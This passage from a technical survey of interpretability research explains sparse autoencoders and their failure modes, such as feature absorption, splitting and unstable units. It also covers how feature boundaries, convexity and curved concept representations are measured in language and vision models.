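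The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The second neuron stores two features in one dimension, as in h = f₁ − f₂. The features don't interfere with each other because an opening mark is never both single and double.

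Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than the size of the circuits because the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had looked for.

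Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that such models will never reach the frontier. They also chose the three circuits they worked out by hand because those circuits seemed simple.

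These models still mix features. On harder tasks, a concept is often spread across several units that also do other things, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models, with thousands of units per layer, are too narrow. Some units also carry information in their level of activity, as the nesting signal does, so knowing when they are on does not fully explain them.

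To get around this problem, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps that translate activation vectors between them. They changed the activation of a sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Each pair of maps amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary consists of the sparse model's units.

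## Recovering features with sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is trained to learn the feature directions that compressed sensing requires, using only unlabeled activation vectors. It has become the standard tool for finding features in language models. Several of its errors follow directly from its training objective.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher runs the network on a large body of text and records one layer's activation vectors. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. The researcher also chooses the number of dictionary units, usually much larger than the number of neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units on one layer of this model.

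An *encoder* turns each activation vector h into one non-negative activation per unit:

z = ReLU(Eh + b).

E holds a row of weights for each unit, and b holds a constant for each. A *decoder* then rebuilds the vector by adding up the units' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c.

Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded vectors:

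|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. On its own, it does not favour one set of directions over another, because a dictionary with two opposite units for each of 768 arbitrary axes would reconstruct every vector perfectly. The second term penalizes activation, so it favours codes in which few units are active, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, an average of 35 to 44 units were active at a time.

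Doubling the length of every direction and halving every activation would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so most implementations fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single feature has strength s, the activation z that minimises (s − z)² + λz is s − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. *TopK* autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. *JumpReLU* autoencoders learn a threshold for each unit and penalise the number of active units, whatever their strength.

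Neither term of the loss refers to the network's own features, and training uses no information about the network's weights, later layers or output. Researchers hope that the network builds each activation vector by adding up a few features, and that the sparsest accurate code uses those same features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats reconstruction and the recovery of a known structure as separate results.

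Squared error measures how large a feature is in the activation vector, which may differ from how much the network relies on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One part of the model represents both names, and its output depends about equally on both. Autoencoders reliably learned units for names in Mary's role but few for names in John's role, whose directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the features for Mary's role, the autoencoders learned more units for John's role.

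*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, whatever the value of λ. Even when features vary separately, good reconstruction is poor evidence of recovery. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 fits to artificial data built from known features, some of which occurred only when others did. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered every feature, and only a small share of the true features had a matching unit.

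### How a specific unit absorbs a general one

In a simple example, the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is the word "short", so the child never occurs without the parent. Both are present in 20% of inputs, and the parent alone is present in 30%. The parent's direction p and the child's direction q are orthogonal unit vectors. The obvious dictionary has one unit for each feature. *Absorption* is an alternative in which the child's unit has the direction q + p, and the parent's unit is inactive whenever the child is present.

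| Features present | Activation vector | Probability | Separate units (parent, child) | With absorption (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | p + q | 0.2 | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| Parent only | p | 0.3 | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | (0,0) | (0,0) |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly. The expected total activation is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 with separate units and 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5 with absorption, so training favours absorption. The encoder can easily produce this pattern by reading the parent's unit along p − q, which gives 1 for the parent alone and 1 − 1 = 0 for the two together.

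*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the effect, also proves that the penalty falls steadily from one dictionary to the other. If the child's unit takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, the expected penalty is 0.2(2 − δ) + 0.3. The proof lets the child's direction grow to a length of √2. If all directions are fixed at length one, the child's activation has to rise to √2 instead, and the penalty falls only to about 0.58, which is still below the 0.7 expected without absorption.

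In experiments with four features, Chanin and colleagues' autoencoders recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the child's unit absorbed the parent's direction. Partial absorption remained even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's unit then responded at 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both were present.

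Chanin and colleagues looked for the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation vectors at the new word. They compared these probes with the best-matching units of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the model, and found that none of the autoencoders matched the probes.

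In one dictionary for the third layer, unit 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean it activates on all such words and no others. But it does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Unit 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction has only about a fifth of unit 6510's alignment with the probe, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" information to the layer.

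The model also depends on this contribution. Silencing unit 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than silencing any other unit. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the unit's direction along the probe, silencing the unit no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including dictionaries for two other models, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general units are completely inactive and one specific unit dominates. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a unit as an alarm. The passages that activate a deception unit might all be clear cases of deception, but they would not reveal the cases that another unit had absorbed.

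### Splitting and merging

When a dictionary gets wider, one unit often *splits* into several narrower ones. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one unit for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. This is fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both units and use them together. The splitting was harder to interpret in the sentences about Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders used ten or more units to represent whether the first or the second name was the right answer, which is a single yes-or-no fact. Each unit covered a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Overfitting does not fully explain the split, because similar units appeared with other random seeds and other training sentences more often than chance would predict.

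The loss can favour such splitting even when the right answer is simple. Makelov and colleagues constructed data from two round clouds of points, so that the ideal dictionary would have one unit per cloud. They show that for any value of λ, even with unlimited data, a large enough dictionary of suitably chosen random units has a lower total loss than the ideal one. This is probably because the points in a cloud differ from its centre, and a large dictionary can reproduce some of those differences, while two units can reproduce little more than the two centres. They add that splitting need not mean that the autoencoder failed, because the yes-or-no fact may not belong to the most economical description of what the model represents.

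A dictionary that is too narrow *merges* features that tend to occur together. Suppose a dictionary has only one unit, and two features at right angles each occur in 30% of inputs, with both occurring in 20% of inputs. A unit for just one of the features misses the other, for an expected squared error of 0.3. A unit halfway between them is exact when both occur and has an error of 0.5 when only one does, for an expected error of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The merged unit has a slightly larger penalty, about 0.42λ instead of 0.3λ, but its total loss is lower unless λ is above about 1.6. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described this effect in 2025 and called it *feature hedging*.

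When the dictionary has spare units, the penalty also favours a separate unit for each combination of colour and shape, because a blue square then needs only one active unit instead of two. So there may be no width at which the dictionary has exactly one unit per feature, because one feature may still be merged with its neighbour at a width where another has already split.

### Whether wider dictionaries converge

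Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries approach one true list of features as they grow. They took a unit from a larger dictionary, added it to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. Some units improved it because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, which was then counted twice.

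A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 between directions (where 1 means the same direction) separated the two groups fairly well. Of the 1,536 units in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed text with this phrase considerably worse. Mean squared error fell with every increase in width, from 2.72 with 768 units to 1.14 with 98,304. These results are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but they don't indicate a width at which a dictionary would be complete.

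Some units in the larger dictionaries resembled several units of a smaller one, as a unit for blue squares might resemble separate units for blue and for squares. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as an activation vector. With 2,304 units, about four of them active per direction, this *meta-SAE* explained 55% of the variance. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns make sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five units the parts belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

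This shows that many of the dictionary's units can be split into smaller meaningful pieces, but not that the network builds Einstein from those pieces. Nearly half of the variance also remains unexplained. Absorption could produce part of the result. A unit for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S" has a direction equal to the sum of the two, and a second autoencoder could separate them. The part for words with a capital E looks very much like a case of this. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several widths and pick the one that suits their task. They remain unsure whether a network has a unique, complete list of indivisible features.

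### Whether repeated runs agree

The results also depend on the autoencoder's random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 units on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They paired each unit with one from the other run, making the pairs as similar as possible. A unit counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the units were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the others.

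Many of the units found in only one run are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, but the second run had no similar unit. A single run therefore misses some meaningful units. The overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with wider dictionaries.

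Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more detailed and somewhat more encouraging picture. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 units on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each unit in a run, how many of the other 95 runs contained a unit with a similar direction. On average, about three quarters did. Their criterion ignores the encoder weights, and their dictionaries are smaller, which probably accounts for part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose. They call a unit unstable if at most 5% of the other runs contain a match and stable if at least 95% do. The proportions depend heavily on the type of autoencoder:

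| Type of autoencoder | Average active units | Variance explained | Unstable units | Stable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

More training reduces the unstable share of TopK units only up to a point. The share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens of text.

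The unstable units also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of units from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. The team removed four unstable units for every stable one, because unstable units are active less often. Removing the stable units still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable units tend to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. A researcher who wants a dependable dictionary can pool the units of several runs, keep the ones that recur most often and train briefly starting from those. Dictionaries built this way explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

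Agreement between runs is still weaker evidence than it looks, because absorption lowers the loss and so pushes every run toward the same absorbed unit. The ReLU autoencoders in the table are by far the most stable, and they use exactly the penalty in Chanin and colleagues' proof. An absorbed unit would be identified in the sense that well-trained runs recover it, but its activations would still not match the inputs where "starts with S" applies.

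### Stable subspaces with unstable units

When a unit from one run fails to reappear in others, those runs may have missed that part of the activation space or covered it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues show how runs can cover the same space with different directions. They created artificial 32-dimensional data from 100 features, with eight active at a time. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. Across runs, the autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but a unit for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

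Any combination of the 20 features sums to a point in the plane, and three units pointing in well-spread directions can rebuild any such point. The data determine the plane but only weakly constrain which directions within it are the features. This is the same freedom as rotating a layer, but confined to one part of the space. Intervening on the whole plane could be repeatable here, even though intervening on a single unit would not be.

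In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable units of one run also accounted well for the unstable units of other runs. This result is less striking than the artificial example because the space is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable units have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the layer's dimension. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have found one mechanism that can produce unstable units, but have not shown that it produces all of them.

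### Visual concepts with holes

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and computes an activation vector for each patch. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) finds that a dictionary unit representing grass is often inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, although one would expect it to be active across the whole lawn. Other units account for those patches.

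They trace part of the problem to the loss, which adds up a separate term for each patch. Shuffling an image's patches along with their codes leaves the total unchanged, so a scattered set of grass patches gives the same loss as a connected one. Yet neighbouring patches carry information about each other. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation vector better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

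Mencattini and colleagues split each patch's code into two parts, one that should change little between neighbouring patches and one that represents local details such as edges. They also added a spatial term to the loss. To test the result, they found the unit that best matched each category in human-drawn outlines of objects and surfaces, and expressed its F1 score as a percentage of a linear probe's. For TopK autoencoders, this percentage rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Reconstruction got worse, mostly for fine detail.

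The holes are therefore at least partly a product of the method. A linear probe detects "grass" from the patches far better than any single unit, so the patches contain the information, but even the improved units reach only about two thirds of the probe's score. The spatial term also builds in the assumption that concepts cover connected regions, which is reasonable for lawns and ceilings. Because the human outlines are biased towards connected regions too, the higher score does not show whether the network itself represents grass as one thing.

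### What reconstruction leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the error h − ĥ between an activation vector and its reconstruction has a lot of structure. They studied public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted the linear map that best predicts the error from the activation vector. On new text, this map explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary. A linear prediction of the error's squared length usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length. Large dictionaries also mostly failed on the same words as small ones.

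Part of this error is what we would expect if the dictionary had missed some features. If a missed feature has a direction, a linear readout can recover its strength from h, so its contribution to the error is roughly a linear function of h. A wider dictionary could learn the feature, and the linearly predictable part of the error did shrink as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, with the number of active units fixed, the rest of the error stayed about the same size while the total number of units grew by orders of magnitude. If this trend continues, wider dictionaries alone will never reconstruct the layer fully.

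Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part did modestly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its units were about five percentage points less interpretable. Leaving out the nonlinear part also worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so it is not harmless noise.

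The nonlinear error could come from the network, for example from features that lie along curves rather than straight lines. It could also come from the autoencoder, because the encoder contains a cut-off that makes its errors nonlinear functions of h even if every feature is a direction.

### Better encoders and nested dictionaries

An encoder can fail even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, each is either absent or present with strength 1, and the decoder has exactly the right directions. The unit for the first feature should output 1 when that feature is present alone or with either of the others, and 0 when only the second is present. No weighted sum with a cut-off can do this, because adding the second or third feature must not change the sum. That forces all the weights to zero, so the unit gives the same output for every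 input. A search over possible codes gets all of these cases right, because the correct code has the smallest total activation of any non-negative code that reproduces the input.

One proposed repair keeps the dictionary and replaces the encoder with a search. Engels and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 9B with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks units one at a time. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left its nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not the main source of that part. However, a search cannot correct any errors in the dictionary's directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that finding the best code for a given dictionary does not show that its units are the intended features.

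Another repair is to train a *nested* dictionary, which must reconstruct the activation vectors several times, for instance with its first thousand units, then its first four thousand, and then all of them. This works against absorption. Suppose that the smallest set contains the unit for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general unit is inactive on "short", the smallest set reconstructs nothing there, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. Since "short" occurs in 20% of inputs, the expected error rises by 0.2, while the expected penalty falls by at most 0.2λ. If the loss includes the penalty only once and λ is below 1, silencing the general unit no longer reduces the total loss.

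HierarchicalTopK, the second type in the table above, similarly trains one dictionary to reconstruct well under several limits on the number of active units. It had fewer than a third as many unstable units as TopK but explained slightly less variance.

The smallest set in a nested dictionary is itself a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries do better by merging features that occur together. Nesting may therefore reduce absorption among specific units but increase merging among general ones. It also assumes that features form levels from general to specific, which suits first letters and words better than colours and shapes.

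### When a dictionary finds nothing

A failed search for a feature is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Lamsiyah and colleagues list other explanations: the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, the design of the dictionary may exclude the feature, the training text may contain too few examples, or the encoder may miss it. They cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 units at a time but 23.4% when it could use 50, although the data contained all 128 in both cases.

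In real models, too, unsupervised autoencoders can fail to isolate usable directions in the model's activations. The probe detects "starts with S" in the activation vector for "short" even though the unit for S is inactive. For the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues used labels to compute directions for the two names and their order. These directions reconstructed the relevant activation vectors well and allowed precise changes to the model's answers. Autoencoders trained on the same sentences gave less control, and with autoencoders trained on general text, a noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more units.

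These defences all require a researcher who already knows what to look for and can label examples of it. They support the claim that particular named properties have directions, but give much less support to the plan to list every feature of a model. That plan needs an unsupervised method to find the features nobody has thought to label, and there is no probe to show when the dictionary has missed them.

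## Where a feature begins and ends

A feature has one boundary among inputs and another in activation space, and a researcher can know either without knowing the other. A threshold on a neuron defines an exact set of activation vectors, regardless of what the photographs that produced them show. Conversely, people might agree on exactly which photographs show horns even though the activation vectors for those photographs are scattered among the vectors for all the other photographs.

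### Which inputs activate a unit

Researchers usually name a dictionary unit by reading texts that activate it, but a unit that responds only to harmful requests may still be inactive on half of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a unit's *sensitivity* as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it.

The language model GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 short passages that activate a unit and prompted to write ten more of the same kind. The unit's sensitivity score is the share of the ten new passages that activate it. The prompt did not describe the unit, so a poor description could not lower the score.

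Tian and colleagues scored 2,061 units from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. An automated test rated 1,347 of them as highly interpretable, but 82 of these activated on at most five of ten new passages, including 23 that activated on at most two. Some of the 82 may be better than these results suggest, because a unit that responds to 70% of similar texts would activate on five or fewer of ten passages about 15% of the time by chance. It would activate on two or fewer only about once in 600 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

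Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 102 passages with a unit's real examples, without telling them where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their unit, the judges rated 79% as indistinguishable from the real examples and only one as unrelated. They gave the same "indistinguishable" rating to 83% of the passages that did activate the unit. They rated all 16 passages written for a different unit as unrelated or weakly related.

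The border of such a unit therefore differs from the one a reader would draw, but it is less clear which border is wrong. The unit may miss cases of a feature that the network does represent, for example because a more specific unit has absorbed them. Or it may follow a narrower property that no reader could guess from 15 passages. This is Räz's problem again, since a sample of cases fits many meanings.

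Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 units and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in seven types of autoencoder, including nested dictionaries, which are supposed to cope better with width. The averages cover only fairly common and simple units, because the study left out those with too few examples and those that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of the units at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the two averages describe rather different selections of units.

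A high sensitivity score is not enough to establish a feature's boundary, because a unit that was active on every text would also score perfectly. Finding the boundary would also require testing texts that fall just outside the feature, such as a polite refusal that resembles a harmful request, and counting how many of them activate the unit. Tian and colleagues suggest that their method of generating texts could help with this, but they have not yet used it that way.

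### Ranges of activation in one neuron

Tian and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whatever its strength. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that strength helps to tell apart the concepts that share a neuron. A neuron might be moderately active for news about technology and more active for news about business. They record the neuron's activations on training texts about one concept, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assign the concept the range

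[μ − τσ, μ + τσ].

They set τ to 2.5. The activations for a single concept roughly follow a normal distribution, so this range contains almost 99% of them.

The bell shape is weak evidence that a concept has a natural range on the neuron. Each of these neurons is a coordinate of a layer's hidden state, which adds up contributions from many parts of the network, and sums of many small contributions tend to be normally distributed. Different ranges for different concepts would be stronger evidence.

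Haider and colleagues tested this by trying to erase one concept at a time. They chose the neurons that were most active for the concept, 50% of the layer in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. In one version they set these neurons to zero for every text. In the other they set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell inside the concept's range. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

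| Model and texts | Erased concept, whole neurons | Erased concept, ranges | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges removed the chosen concept about as well as silencing whole neurons, and did less damage to other concepts and to Llama's general ability to predict text. When Haider and colleagues silenced whole neurons for a news topic, perplexity (which is higher when predictions are worse) rose from 7.0 to 12.8. It rose only to 8.0 when they used ranges.

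In Llama, however, the other concepts still lost about half to two thirds of their accuracy. This can happen when one concept's range includes many of another's activations. For example, if two concepts have equally wide bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, the first concept's range includes 69% of the second's activations. Setting τ to 1 would reduce this to 16%, but the range would then miss 32% of the first concept's own activations. The means must be almost five standard deviations apart for a range to include 99% of one concept's activations and only 1% of the other's.

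The activation ranges of real concepts often overlap heavily. When Haider and colleagues compared pairs of emotions on Llama's neurons, the overlap was more than half in 76% of comparisons and less than a quarter in only 4%. Overlap was lower for encyclopedia categories in GPT-2, where two thirds of comparisons showed less than a quarter. Overlap is greatest in early layers. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the ranges for different topics only begin to separate around the fifth or sixth. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that ranges cannot completely separate the concepts on a neuron.

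GPT-2 had also been fine-tuned to sort texts into these same topics. The concepts are therefore its output classes, and the growing distance between their ranges may just be class separation.

Ranges also depend on the choice of coordinates. A set of ranges, one per neuron, defines a box in activation space aligned with the neuron axes. If the layer is rotated, the same activation vectors generally no longer fill such a box. A feature's region should preferably be defined by a property that rotation preserves, such as convexity.

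### Gärdenfors's convex concepts

A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has argued since 1990 that the concepts people find natural have this shape. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) describes a *conceptual space* in which distance represents dissimilarity. The space consists of domains such as colour, shape and size, each with its own dimensions. The dimensions of colour, for example, are hue, saturation and brightness. A natural property, such as red, is a convex region of a single domain. A concept such as "dog" combines regions from several domains, including shape, sound and smell, and some of these count for more than others.

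Under the theory, no language should have a basic colour word that means "green or orange", because the word would leave out the shades between the two, such as yellow. Gärdenfors cites supporting studies of colour words in many languages.

Convexity would also help to explain how children learn a word from very few examples. A child could average the examples of each category into a *prototype* and assign every new object to the nearest one. This rule always produces convex regions. An activation vector h is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q if |h − p|² < |h − q|². Both sides contain |h|², so it cancels, leaving

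p·h − |p|²/2 > q·h − |q|²/2.

Sorting h by its nearest prototype is a kind of linear classification because it compares linear readouts of h, so every boundary between two categories is flat.

Convexity alone does not make a concept natural, though. In the animal classifier, the activation vectors with neuron 5 above 0.7 form a convex region even if the neuron responds to both horns and fence posts. Gärdenfors avoids this problem by basing distances on people's judgments of similarity, since people do not judge horns and fence posts to be alike, but distances in activation space may not match those judgments.

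### Measuring convexity layer by layer

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures to test whether the regions in which a network predicts a given class are convex.

*Euclidean convexity* is measured by taking two inputs that the network assigns to the same class and marking ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activation vectors. Each point is then fed into the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network still assigns to that class.

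The XOR network shows how this score can change across a layer. If an output above 0.5 counts as "true", the network classifies (0,0) and (1,1) as "false". But half of the line between them falls in the "true" region, including the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. The hidden layer maps the same two inputs to (0,0) and (2,1). The output is 0 everywhere on the line between these points, so the score for this pair rises from about a half to 1.

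*Graph convexity* uses only activation vectors that real inputs produce. Tětková and colleagues link each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path through these links between two vectors from the same class. The score is the share of intermediate vectors on the path that belong to that class. It is 1 if the two vectors are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them. The measure allows for curved regions, because a path can follow a bend that a straight line would cut across.

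A perfect Euclidean score in the final layer is no evidence for Gärdenfors's theory, because a linear classifier guarantees it. If the cow score exceeds the dog score at both ends of a line, it also does so everywhere in between, because both scores change at a constant rate along the line. This would be true even if all the weights were random, so only the earlier layers can provide evidence.

Tětková and colleagues studied five networks, one each for photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, wrist movements and images of blood cells. All were first trained on unlabelled data. In the wrist-movement network, Euclidean convexity was already about 80% in the first layer measured and rose to the guaranteed 100% in the last. In the newsgroup network, Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half, while graph convexity stayed about the same throughout. In the spoken-digit network, both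 measures generally rose with depth. Fine-tuning on labelled data usually made the regions more convex.

Graph convexity stayed below 100% even in final layers, sometimes far below. A class can consist of several separate clusters, and the shortest path between them in the graph can run through members of another class. The straight line between the clusters would still lie inside the class's region, but it may pass through activation vectors that no real input produces.

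All the scores were well above what shuffled labels would give, which is about 25% for graph convexity with four classes. This baseline is easy to beat, because networks tend to classify similar activation vectors in similar ways, while shuffled labels don't depend on similarity. The later layers also have an advantage on the Euclidean measure. If the layers after a given point acted almost linearly, the regions at that point would be almost convex for the same reason as in the final layer. A comparison with untrained networks would help show how much of the convexity comes from learning.

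The theory also predicts that convex concepts are easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues found that classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning were recognised better afterwards, but the correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation between classes. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a notice about the later journal version, Jensen (2025) says that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a task. That claim is too strong for correlations of this size. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, also found a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behaviour in vision models.

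These regions all belong to classes, so the results say little about the limits of a feature such as "horn".

### Days on a circle

Some concepts have a natural order that a single region cannot represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in only one value, such as the day of the week. They then plotted the activation vectors along the directions in which they varied most. The days formed a circle in the order of the week, as earlier research had found. Colours formed a curved surface, with hues arranged in a circle. Temperatures, ages and years also formed smooth shapes. Researchers call such a shape a *manifold*, although Bhalla and colleagues note that nobody has shown these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

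They also moved activation vectors from the average for one day towards the average for another. As the vector moved from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that the model uses the positions, but it is a weak test of the circle. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days is at 90% of the radius, so the line stays close to the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is at only 22% of the radius, close to the centre, where no day lies. A stronger test would compare moving between distant days along the straight line with moving between them around the circle.

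If the circle is a single feature, its vehicle is a plane and its value is an angle. But seven ordinary features could produce the same picture. Suppose each day has its own one-dimensional feature, and the association between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week. In a table of these associations, every row is a shifted copy of the row above. The main directions of variation of such a table are waves that come in pairs. If neighbouring days are the most strongly associated, the leading pair normally places day d at

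(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

which is a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues' text autoencoder arranged the twelve months in this way, although each month was a separate word with its own direction. Bhalla and colleagues themselves build on research that traces curved representations to symmetries in the statistics of text.

The steering experiment is consistent with both accounts. Moving from Wednesday to Thursday could change one angle, or it could weaken a Wednesday feature and strengthen a Thursday feature. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items occur together, but days of the week do occur together, so this check does not rule out the rival account.

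Removing the plane from the activation vectors would be more informative. If the model could still tell the days apart, each day would also have to be represented outside the plane. If it could not, training might have fit seven features into the plane, or there might be only one feature. A sentence that mentions both Monday and Thursday could help distinguish these two possibilities, because separate features can be active together and add up, while a single angle has only one value at a time.

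### A curve for counting characters

Language models receive text as tokens, but they can learn to break lines at a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention heads then twist the curve to compare the current count with the line width. The model represents its estimates of the remaining space and the next word's length at right angles, so a linear boundary can separate cases where it should break the line from cases where it should continue.

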